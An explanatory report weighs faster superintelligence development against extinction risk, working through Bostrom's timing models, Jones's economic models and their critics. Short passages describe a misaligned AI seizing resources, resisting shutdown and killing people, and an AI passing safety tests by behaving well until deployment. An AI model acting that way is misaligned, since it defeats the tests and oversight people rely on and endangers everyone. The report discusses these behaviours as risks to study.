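# Accepting extinction risk to speed up AI: how to weigh natural deaths against human extinction

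## What is being weighed against what?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, usually by first building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across the full range of cognitive work. Superintelligence might prevent most of the deaths that ageing and disease now cause, but it might also kill everyone. Developing it faster would bring any medical benefits to people who would otherwise die before they arrived, but it might also make human extinction more likely than if development went slower.

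People have begun to argue about this trade-off quantitatively. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in early 2026, presents a model in which people alive today often do best by accepting quite a high risk. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that companies must slow down.

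### The two outcomes

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what people want or need. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to seize resources and prevent people from shutting it down, and people would be an obstacle to both. It could kill them, for example with engineered pathogens or by taking over the land, energy and infrastructure they depend on, and they would have little defence against a more capable system.

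An aligned superintelligence, one whose goals fit what people want and need, could do medical research much faster than people can. Bostrom expects cures for all diseases and treatments that return old people to youthful health, including the regrowth of neurons destroyed by Alzheimer's disease. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is more guarded and explains the mechanism in more detail. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, happen about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and he thinks they depend more on ingenuity than on money. Many AI researchers, designing and running experiments in parallel, might make such discoveries ten times as often. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten, and might double the human lifespan to 150.

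Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in a single year, because cells take days to grow and animal and human trials take months or years. He also thinks existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse, a less hopeful view than Bostrom's. Amodei admits that all of this is guesswork, and he runs a company that sells AI. The case for speed can hold even if these details are wrong, but it does require superintelligence to cut deaths a great deal, and to do so sooner than human researchers would.

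### Now or never, sooner or later, and at what price

People who argue about the trade often have different choices in mind.

Bostrom compares the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill her, but without it she can expect to live only some months. Some critics of AI development have instead compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because it implies that there is a safe alternative. On Bostrom's comparison, even a large risk can be worth taking, since everyone now alive will otherwise die.

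Hardly anyone argues that superintelligence should never be built, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. So most of the disagreement is about timing. The heart patient can put off the operation until a better surgeon is available, but she may die before then. Waiting makes sense for her only because the danger of the operation can change. Delay can likewise make AI safer only if the probability of disaster can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this probability isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll, because it depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it.

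A company or government usually has to choose between specific options, such as releasing a system this spring or spending another year on testing and releasing a somewhat safer one, rather than pick the best date from all possible dates. It must decide whether the time gained is worth the added risk. A useful number for this decision is the exchange rate between the two, which is the reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, that would justify one year of delay.

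Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person may think that building superintelligence at a 10% risk of extinction is better than never building it, but still refuse to build it this year if another year of work would lower the risk to 8%.

### Whose lives count

Extinction risk here means the chance that every human dies. Existential risk also includes outcomes where people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its potential. The difference matters more to someone who cares about everything that might come later than to someone who cares only about whether people now alive survive.

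Philosophers call one of these outlooks the person-affecting view. On this view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this debate usually means people alive now. On the other, the impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people also count, whoever they turn out to be.

The two views tend to give different answers because delay and extinction harm different people. A year of delay would lead to the deaths of some people alive today, while extinction would kill all of them and prevent all future lives. Someone who counts only people alive today is weighing the deaths of some of them against the deaths of all of them, and may well conclude that a small reduction in risk doesn't justify a long wait. Someone who also counts future lives will think extinction is so much worse that even a small reduction is worth waiting for.

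In 2003 Bostrom argued from the impersonal view that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In his 2026 paper he takes the person-affecting view, leaves the impersonal one for later work, and concludes mostly in favour of moving quickly.

Whether someone should favor speeding up AI depends on more than whose lives they care about. A person who cares only about those now alive should want to wait if waiting makes superintelligence much safer, while someone who cares about all future generations might want to hurry if another danger, such as an engineered disease, could end humanity during the wait.

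### The simplest sum

Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), updated with United Nations figures, gives 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day, in a population of about 8.2 billion. Bostrom's rounder figure is accurate enough here. It includes deaths from accidents as well as from ageing and disease, but this report calls them all natural deaths, meaning deaths that occur without advanced AI.

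170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million deaths a year

62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76% of everyone alive

Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, ends natural deaths. Delaying it by a year then means 62 million more deaths. If the delay also lowers extinction risk by *r*, it saves *r* × 8.2 billion lives in expectation. So if all deaths count equally and nothing else matters, a year of delay must cut extinction risk by about 0.76 percentage points (62 million ÷ 8.2 billion) to break even. The same figure is the break-even risk for having superintelligence a year earlier, meaning the most added extinction risk that the lives saved could offset.

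In the earlier example, waiting a year lowers the risk from 10% to 8%. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 164 million lives in expectation, far more than the 62 million lost in the meantime, so waiting is better. If the year's work lowered the risk only to 9.8%, it would save about 16 million lives in expectation. By this calculation, it would then be better to go ahead at once, even with a 10% chance of extinction. This may seem startling, but it follows because the calculation counts only changes in the risk and sets no limit on the total risk.

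The calculation also slightly overstates how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to break even, because some of the people who die during that year would have died in the catastrophe if the launch had come sooner and gone wrong. If *p* is the risk of launching at once, the break-even reduction is closer to (1 − *p*) × 0.76 percentage points, which is 0.61 points if *p* is 20% and 0.38 if it is 50%. The correction hardly matters for small risks.

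The 0.76% figure applies to a single decision about a single year. A society that accepted that much extra risk of extinction every year for a century would more likely than not be extinct by the end of it.

### What the sum takes for granted

This calculation rests on at least five assumptions: that all deaths are equally bad, that future people do not count, that faster AI development saves lives, that delaying it reduces the risk of extinction, and that someone is entitled to make the choice. The following sections examine each assumption, because changing any one of them can greatly change the answer.

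Most people who die of natural causes are old, and the share is rising. According to the United Nations, people aged 80 or over accounted for 17% of deaths in 1995 and will account for more than half by the late 2050s. Extinction would kill everyone, and the world's median age is a little over 30. If a death is worse the more years it takes away, then 62 million natural deaths may be a smaller loss than 62 million deaths drawn evenly from the population. But this depends on what the new medicine can do. A woman of 85 who gets her youth back gains about as much as a man of 30 whose ageing stops, but she gains only a few years if doctors can cure her cancer but not her ageing.

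Leaving out future people makes a larger difference. Suppose that, without extinction, another 82 billion people would be born, and that their lives count as much as anyone's. That is about 620 years of births at the 2025 rate of 132 million a year, a short future by the standards of most writers on the subject. The loss from extinction would then be eleven times as large, and the break-even reduction for a year's delay would fall from 0.76 points to about 0.07. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects to Bostrom's paper partly on this ground. He says he cares about future generations, and a calculation confined to existing people leaves that concern out.

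If superintelligence's cures arrive eight years after its launch because trials and manufacture take time, delaying the launch by a year still delays the cures by a year. The delay would therefore lead to roughly one year's worth of deaths that the cures could have prevented. If superintelligence prevented only half of natural deaths, a year's delay would lead to 31 million deaths, and the break-even figure would drop to 0.38 points. It would also drop if many people never got the treatments, or if human researchers found some of them during the wait.

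A one-year delay has to lower extinction risk by 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile, and the arithmetic doesn't show whether it would. How hard that is depends on the starting risk. If the risk starts at 20%, developers would need to remove less than a twentieth of it. If it starts at 1%, they would need to remove about three-quarters. If it starts at 0.5%, no amount of progress in one year could justify the wait, because even eliminating the risk would gain only half a point.

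Amodei's September essay contains the hopeful estimate that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. A year's delay might be worthwhile on either view. If it cut the risk from 20% to 15%, the remaining risk would be far from small, but the five-point reduction would be more than six times what the simple sum requires.

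A heart patient consents to her own operation, but nobody could launch a superintelligence on those terms, because the risk would fall on everyone alive, including people who would rather take their chances with old age. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. A more accurate break-even figure would not answer his objection, because getting the numbers right would not give anyone the right to act on them for eight billion other people.

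## How much risk would buy people alive today longer lives?

Bostrom counts years of life rather than deaths, because a count of deaths would not distinguish between someone who gains a few months from superintelligence and someone who gains centuries. He asks which choice would give people alive today the most years on average, first assuming that superintelligence must be built now or never, and then assuming that they can wait for the technology to become safer.

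### Now or never

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence will either kill everyone at once or, if it goes well, lead to rejuvenation medicine that holds everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

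If *x* is the probability of extinction, launching now gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That beats never launching when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

The general version allows for other lifespans and for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they gained only 20 years, and so had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would rise to 67%.

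Several readers thought Bostrom would accept a 97% risk. He replied that the figure shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. The distinction is real, but the misreading is partly his fault, because he headed his own table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk". One reader illustrated the distinction with a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A policy that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each would then count as raising life expectancy, since the average would be 42 years. Bostrom answered by appealing to two things that an average of life-years leaves out. He said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the totals match, and that some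 people also object to such unequal outcomes.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk over time. If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and to about 17% after ten. The continuous rate of this decline, λ, is 0.105 for progress of 10% a year. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people care about a year of life just because it comes later.

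Waiting is worthwhile as long as a little more of it brings people more than it costs them. Let *p* be the current risk, and let *V* be the value of the long life that follows a successful launch, which is 1 ÷ (*m*₁ + ρ). At yearly rates, waiting has these effects:

- People live another year of ordinary life, worth 1.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth λ*pV*.
- Some people die before the launch and the rest get their long lives later, which costs (*m*₀ + ρ)(1 − *p*)*V*.

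The gains and the cost are equal when 1 + λ*pV* = (*m*₀ + ρ)(1 − *p*)*V*. Solving for *p* gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + ρ + λ)

If the risk is already below *p*\*, launching at once is best. With no discounting and no safety progress, *p*\* is 97%, the same as in the now-or-never model.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, then without discounting *p*\* is 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or about 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the wait in this model. Waiting would still raise average remaining life from 700 years to about 910, because a person's chance of reaching the long life would rise from 50% to 64%. With a discount rate of 3%, *p*\* falls to 15.1% and the wait grows to 11.3 years, because discounting reduces the value of the distant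 centuries that a successful launch would bring but barely reduces the loss from an early death in a failed launch.

Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The table gives some of his undiscounted results, with one correction. A reader found that the wait for a 95% risk and 1% progress should be 31.4 years, not the 14.3 Bostrom printed.

| Risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
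|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

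An earlier launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone, or very slow, because people die while the launch becomes hardly any safer. If the risk starts at 50% and researchers remove 2% of it each year, it falls by about one percentage point in the first year. The deaths during that year are as bad as about 1.2 points of added risk, so the formula favours launching immediately, despite the 50% risk. From the same starting risk, the longest optimal wait is about 9.6 years, when researchers remove nearly 8% of the risk each year.

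### Better lives and the value of extra years

Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. Bostrom measures this in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which weight each year by how good it is to live. In the same case of a 50% risk, 10% yearly progress and a 3% discount rate, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 4.1 if it is ten times as good. The wait never falls below about 3.6 years, however good the new life would be, because a better life after the launch makes it more important that the launch succeeds as well as more urgent to launch.

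Improving the quality of life also reverses how impatience affects the wait. If life only gets longer, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If it also gets twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as valuable as one of 40, but most people probably don't feel that way. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore sets the value of *x* years proportional to *x* raised to the power 1 − γ. He takes his middle value, γ = 0.26, from research on how people value length of life. At that value, doubling a life makes it only 67% more valuable. This raises the best wait in the example from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the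 risk at launch from about 25% to 21%.

That change is small partly because γ is small. A person with γ = 0.26 would refuse the coin flip but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for a doubled lifespan, which many people would find reckless. Even Bostrom's most cautious setting, γ = 0.35, lowers the acceptable chance of death only to about 36%. The change is also small because Bostrom applies γ after discounting. By then the long life is worth about 65 discounted QALYs and the ordinary one about 18, so the curve acts on a ratio of less than four to one.

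Caution can still leave a high risk. With progress of only 1% a year, people would wait 4.4 years under the same calculation and then launch at a risk of 48%.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may progress unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can study it directly, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

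He models this by splitting the time between AGI becoming available and its wide deployment into stages. Researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The risk would then be about 39% when AGI arrives. The best pause from that point is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 20%.

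Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the first five years as well. The best plan is now to reach AGI immediately and pause for the same 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than with no speed-up or pause. The risk at launch would be about 26%, which is higher than 20% but well below the 39% with no speed-up or pause. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. At a starting risk of 80%, however, the best plan in this scenario is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

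The length of the best pause depends heavily on the assumed schedule of safety progress. The same few waits (3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years) recur throughout Bostrom's table of results, and these are the points at which he assumes progress slows. If the burst of safety progress lasted three years instead of about one, many of the best pauses would be longer. The table shows that people should use such a burst if there is one, but it is not evidence that the burst would last about a year.

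The plan also depends on the developer pausing. In the example, a developer who rushed to AGI and deployed it without pausing would launch at a 50% risk, worse than if nobody had hurried. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, so it might not be able to pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still being developed, and the companies would be unable to slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Like Bostrom, Christiano hopes that advanced AI will help solve the safety problem, but he thinks some of the slowing down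 has to happen before it is built, since people may have no chance to slow down afterwards.

The death rate could also change around the time AGI arrives. If it fell to its post-launch level during the pause, perhaps because narrower AI systems produced effective anti-ageing drugs, the best pause in the example would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If it doubled, the best pause would still be 1.3 years, though in some other cases it would shrink by more than half. Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to raise the death rate than lower it, because drugs need long trials while new weapons could spread quickly. One reader objected that he gives no probability for life extension without superintelligence, even though he says it could delay the best launch date considerably.

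### Letting tests decide

A real decision-maker wouldn't know the risk that an AI system would cause catastrophe. In Bostrom's final model, the risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, with an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

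A single pass therefore quadruples the odds that the system is the safer of these two. It does much less to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since such systems pass 90% and 80% of the time. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a rule in advance instead of a date, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

In the scenario where AGI is five years away, Bostrom finds that testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected value rises by 1.3% in the first scenario and 3% in the second.

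The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often. But a misaligned system that recognised a test and behaved well until deployment would pass however dangerous it was, and repeated passes would encourage people to launch it. Bostrom himself adds the condition that decision-makers must be willing to change their plans in response to the results.

### Which assumptions matter most

Bostrom says he picked the 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. The 97% depends on them, but they have little effect on the best time to launch. The table below starts from a 50% risk, 10% yearly progress and no discounting, then changes one input at a time in Bostrom's formula.

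| Change | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years |
| People live forever after a successful launch | 9.1 years |
| They live 120 more years | 12.9 years |
| They live 60 more years | 19.5 years |
| The starting risk is 25% | 2.8 years |
| Researchers remove 2% of the risk each year | Launch at once |
| Researchers remove 50% of the risk each year | 3.9 years |
| 1% of people die each year before the launch | 17.3 years |
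| 0.76% of people die each year before the launch | 20.0 years |

The row for 120 years roughly matches Amodei's guess of a 150-year lifespan, for a person aged 30. Once superintelligence multiplies people's remaining years several times, further centuries hardly affect the timing. Discounting makes them matter even less. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years and an endless life are both worth about 33 undiscounted years. If life gets longer but no better, the now-or-never limit at that rate is 44%, less than half of the well-known 97%.

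The death rate before the launch matters much more. Bostrom uses a constant 2.5% a year so that people have an average of 40 years left. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of a delay. The actual figure is 62 million (0.76%), because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The model gets the average remaining lifespan about right but places far too many of the deaths in the next few years, which makes a short delay look much more harmful than it is.

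Using 0.76% throughout would be wrong in the other direction, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The formula depends on their death rate at launch. If that rate had risen to 1%, the best wait with a starting risk of 50% would be about 17 years instead of 9.4. With a starting risk of 20%, it would be more than eight years instead of Bostrom's eight months. The correction is smaller in his fuller models because they include impatience, which also discourages waiting. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, it lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to about ten. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest therefore depends partly on a simplification that favours speed.

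The other decisive inputs are the starting risk and the rate of safety progress, and nobody can measure either. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Christiano's view that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50% chance of ending disastrously. The risk of extinction, which Bostrom's model uses, may be lower, since a disaster need not kill everyone. But even at a 50% risk of extinction, the best wait could be anything from nothing to almost ten years, depending on how fast researchers could reduce that risk.

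Bostrom argues that because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, plausibly as high as 100%. This argument holds only if the survivors also get long, good lives. Some of his readers think the opposite is at least as likely, and that many people could end up in permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controls it. Bostrom's model includes no outcome worse than death, and adding one would lower the risk worth taking.

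People also differ from the average. Someone who would never get the new treatments would gain no extra years of life, so any added risk of extinction is a loss for them, even if the average person gains centuries. Old and sick people would do best with an earlier launch than the average person would.

### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom says he is examining only part of the question. He leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, since nobody can simply choose a date for superintelligence and a badly designed pause could backfire.

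Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, thinks it doesn't keep to these limits. He objects to its unconditional claims, such as the statement in the conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. Bostrom pointed out that the title restricts the paper to existing people. Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so readers can't tell from the title that the analysis ignores that concern.

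Bostrom states his scope clearly in the title and abstract, but Habryka is right about some sentences. In one version of the introduction, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect longer lives if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, he writes only that this is plausible. The weaker claim fits the argument better because the result depends on guesses about medicine and risk.

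The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want things that QALYs don't measure, such as happy lives for their children, a world they can understand and a world that doesn't end. Even if only existing people matter, what they want should still count. This objection would remain even if Bostrom had qualified every sentence.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. In the paper, he suggests that concern for children favours a later launch, concern for parents favours an earlier one, and the two may roughly cancel out. Nothing similar offsets a wish for the world not to end, and he said that this wish belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off. He sees the person-affecting view as one component of a more complicated ethical view and thinks it worth finding out what it implies, but he wrote that he wouldn't defend it as correct or as his own view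 all things considered.

Another reader tested how the results would change if people cared modestly about later generations, enough to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Waiting somewhat longer than would maximize people's own life expectancy reduces it only slightly, because the greater chance of a successful launch largely offsets the deaths during the extra years. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting 15 years instead of 9.4 would reduce life expectancy by only about 4% and nearly halve the risk at launch, from 19% to 10%.

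## How much risk do economic models accept?

Bostrom's model measures both the gains and the losses from AI in years of life. Economists usually count income as well, because AI might make people far richer. They then need to know how much extra consumption would make up for a chance of dying. They already have a way to price that chance, which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety.

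### The price of a year of life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the money would prevent one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies commonly set it at about $10 million. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, spreads it over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which makes $250,000 a year. He puts consumption at about $40,000 per person a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The ratio is above one because people pay for safety by giving up the things they need least, but would lose everything if they died.

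In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in an economics journal in 2024), Jones extends this price to extinction. A 1% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 1% chance of dying, so he multiplies one person's loss by the size of the population. He does the same with the gains from growth, so the population cancels out. Under this method, extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths. Jones admits that many people would not treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

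### A single gamble

Economists use "utility" for how good a year is for the person living it. Jones gives death a utility of zero and sets today's consumption, *c*, at 1. A number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, determines how fast extra consumption loses its value. Bostrom applied a similar curve to years of life, with γ at 0.26, but economists who apply it to consumption mostly use values of 1 or more. Once Jones has fixed a year of life at six years of consumption, utility today is 6 whatever γ is, and it grows with consumption like this:

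- γ = 1 (logarithmic, or log, utility): 6 + ln *c*
- γ = 2: 7 − 1/*c*
- γ = 3: 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²)

Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, with no upper limit, but at γ = 2 utility never rises above 7, however rich people become.

A one-time gamble with extinction risk *x* breaks even when (1 − *x*) × *u*(*c*) = 6, where *u*(*c*) is utility after a success. If consumption rises tenfold under log utility, *u*(*c*) is 6 + 2.3 = 8.3, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. If consumption becomes infinite at γ = 2, *u*(*c*) is 7, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

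| Consumption after a success | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Rises tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Rises a hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 7.7% |
| Becomes infinite | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 7.7% |

At γ = 2, the first doubling already justifies more than half the risk that infinite wealth would.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

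Jones's first model is about how long to use AI rather than whether to use it. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction. When people switch it off, the growth and the risk stop. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk occur immediately.

At today's living standards, another year of AI with a 1% risk of extinction adds 10% to consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should run the AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them but being alive matters as much as ever, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten, because the 1% risk is then equivalent to a 10% loss, which equals the gain.

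Under log utility, the stopping point comes when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%, which is the source of the one-in-three figure that people often quote from the paper. At γ = 2, the stopping point comes after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4%. At γ = 3, it comes after 2.4 years, when that chance is 2%.

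The one-in-three figure also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, the first year of AI brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so people should never switch it on, even under log utility. At 1.5%, the same formula implies running AI for about seven years, with a total risk of just under 10%. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, so the 33% shows what log utility can imply but is not a general measure of how much risk is worth taking.

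### If people would get richer anyway

The first model assumes no growth without AI, which overstates the benefit of AI. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds ordinary growth of 2% a year whenever AI is off. In the case where this change matters most, the optimal time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Jones makes the same correction in his second model, where people either adopt AI at a one-time risk of extinction or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare, also discounts the future at 1% a year. At γ = 2, the break-even risk is 4.9% if AI raises growth to 10%, and 7.1% if it makes consumption infinite immediately. The 7.1% is half the 14% from the single gamble because, after discounting, ordinary growth would provide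 half the benefit of infinite wealth. The break-even risks are 1.9% and 2.6% at γ = 3, and 35% and 93% with γ just above 1.

Even these limits hold only if the wealth arrives at the same time as the danger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that the wealth may come later. Production and research depend on many steps, and the slowest steps hold back growth until AI can do nearly all of them, whereas misused AI can cause great harm by disrupting just one. If infinite consumption came 20 years after the extinction risk, the 7.1% limit in his earlier model would fall to about 3.3%.

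### Longer lives instead of richer ones

Gains in life expectancy change these results far more than gains in consumption do. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, life expectancy in Jones's model doubles from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, the break-even risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% with fast growth, and from 7.1% to 30% with infinite consumption. At γ = 3, it rises from about 2% to about 27% in both cases.

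The reason is that a second car adds less to a life than the first, but in this model the 150th year adds as much as the 50th, apart from discounting. At his discount rate, halving the death rate makes a person's remaining life worth a third more, which alone justifies up to a 25% risk of extinction. Infinite wealth raises that limit by only about five percentage points. Using Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years for the lifespan would raise it to about 50%.

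Jones assumes that additional years keep their value. If they lost value along Bostrom's curve, the 25% limit would fall to about 19%. If human researchers would halve the death rate without AI, people would gain only wealth from the gamble, and the limit would drop to about 6%. So unless utility is close to logarithmic, an economic case for accepting a large risk has to rest on cures that people could not get without AI.

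### Future people and discounting

Jones's 1% discount rate already has the birth rate subtracted from it, so it can describe either someone who ignores future people and discounts at 1% a year, or someone who counts newborns and discounts faster.

When he lowers this net rate to −0.45%, later years get much more weight, and the limit moves in opposite directions for the two kinds of benefit. With infinite consumption and no medical progress, the limit at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%.

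That 91% comes more from population growth than from longer lives. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. Total welfare rises about elevenfold, although each life only doubles in length. In another of his examples, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, a doubled lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%. In slides from August 2025, Jones reports a limit of 25% when the death rate halves, even if the planner doesn't discount later generations. People still discount their own later years, so each generation's welfare rises by a third, as before.

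*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, an online forum post, tests other ways of valuing a larger population. Suppose AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The break-even risk is 52% if welfare rises in proportion to the number of people, 36% if it rises with the logarithm of that number, and 8% if the value of each additional person falls faster still.

All these limits are for a now-or-never choice. Waiting for a safer version would still give almost all later generations the same long lives.

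### How fast does money lose its value?

Jones prefers γ above 1 partly because log utility would justify almost certain extinction for a chance at infinite wealth, which he finds unappealing. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York cites evidence for a γ below 1. Studies find that when income rises by 1%, the amount people will pay for safety rises by 0.5% to 1%. In Jones's formula, that percentage equals γ plus one-sixth, so γ should be between about 0.3 and 0.8. A tenfold rise in consumption would then justify an extinction risk of 33% to 49%.

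This is a serious objection to the low limits, since Jones takes the value of life from the same kind of evidence. But researchers can observe people only at today's incomes. A curve that fits those incomes may be badly wrong about someone a hundred times richer, and the case for large risks depends on that part of the curve.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person already consumes, which an average doesn't show. At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a 14% risk for someone on the average American income, 29% for someone who consumes half as much, and only 7% for someone who consumes twice as much. Poorer people have more to gain from the gamble, if the new wealth reaches them.

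The value of a life is also uncertain. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000. If a life is still valued at $10 million, a year of life is worth about 4.5 years of consumption instead of six, and the 14% becomes 18%.

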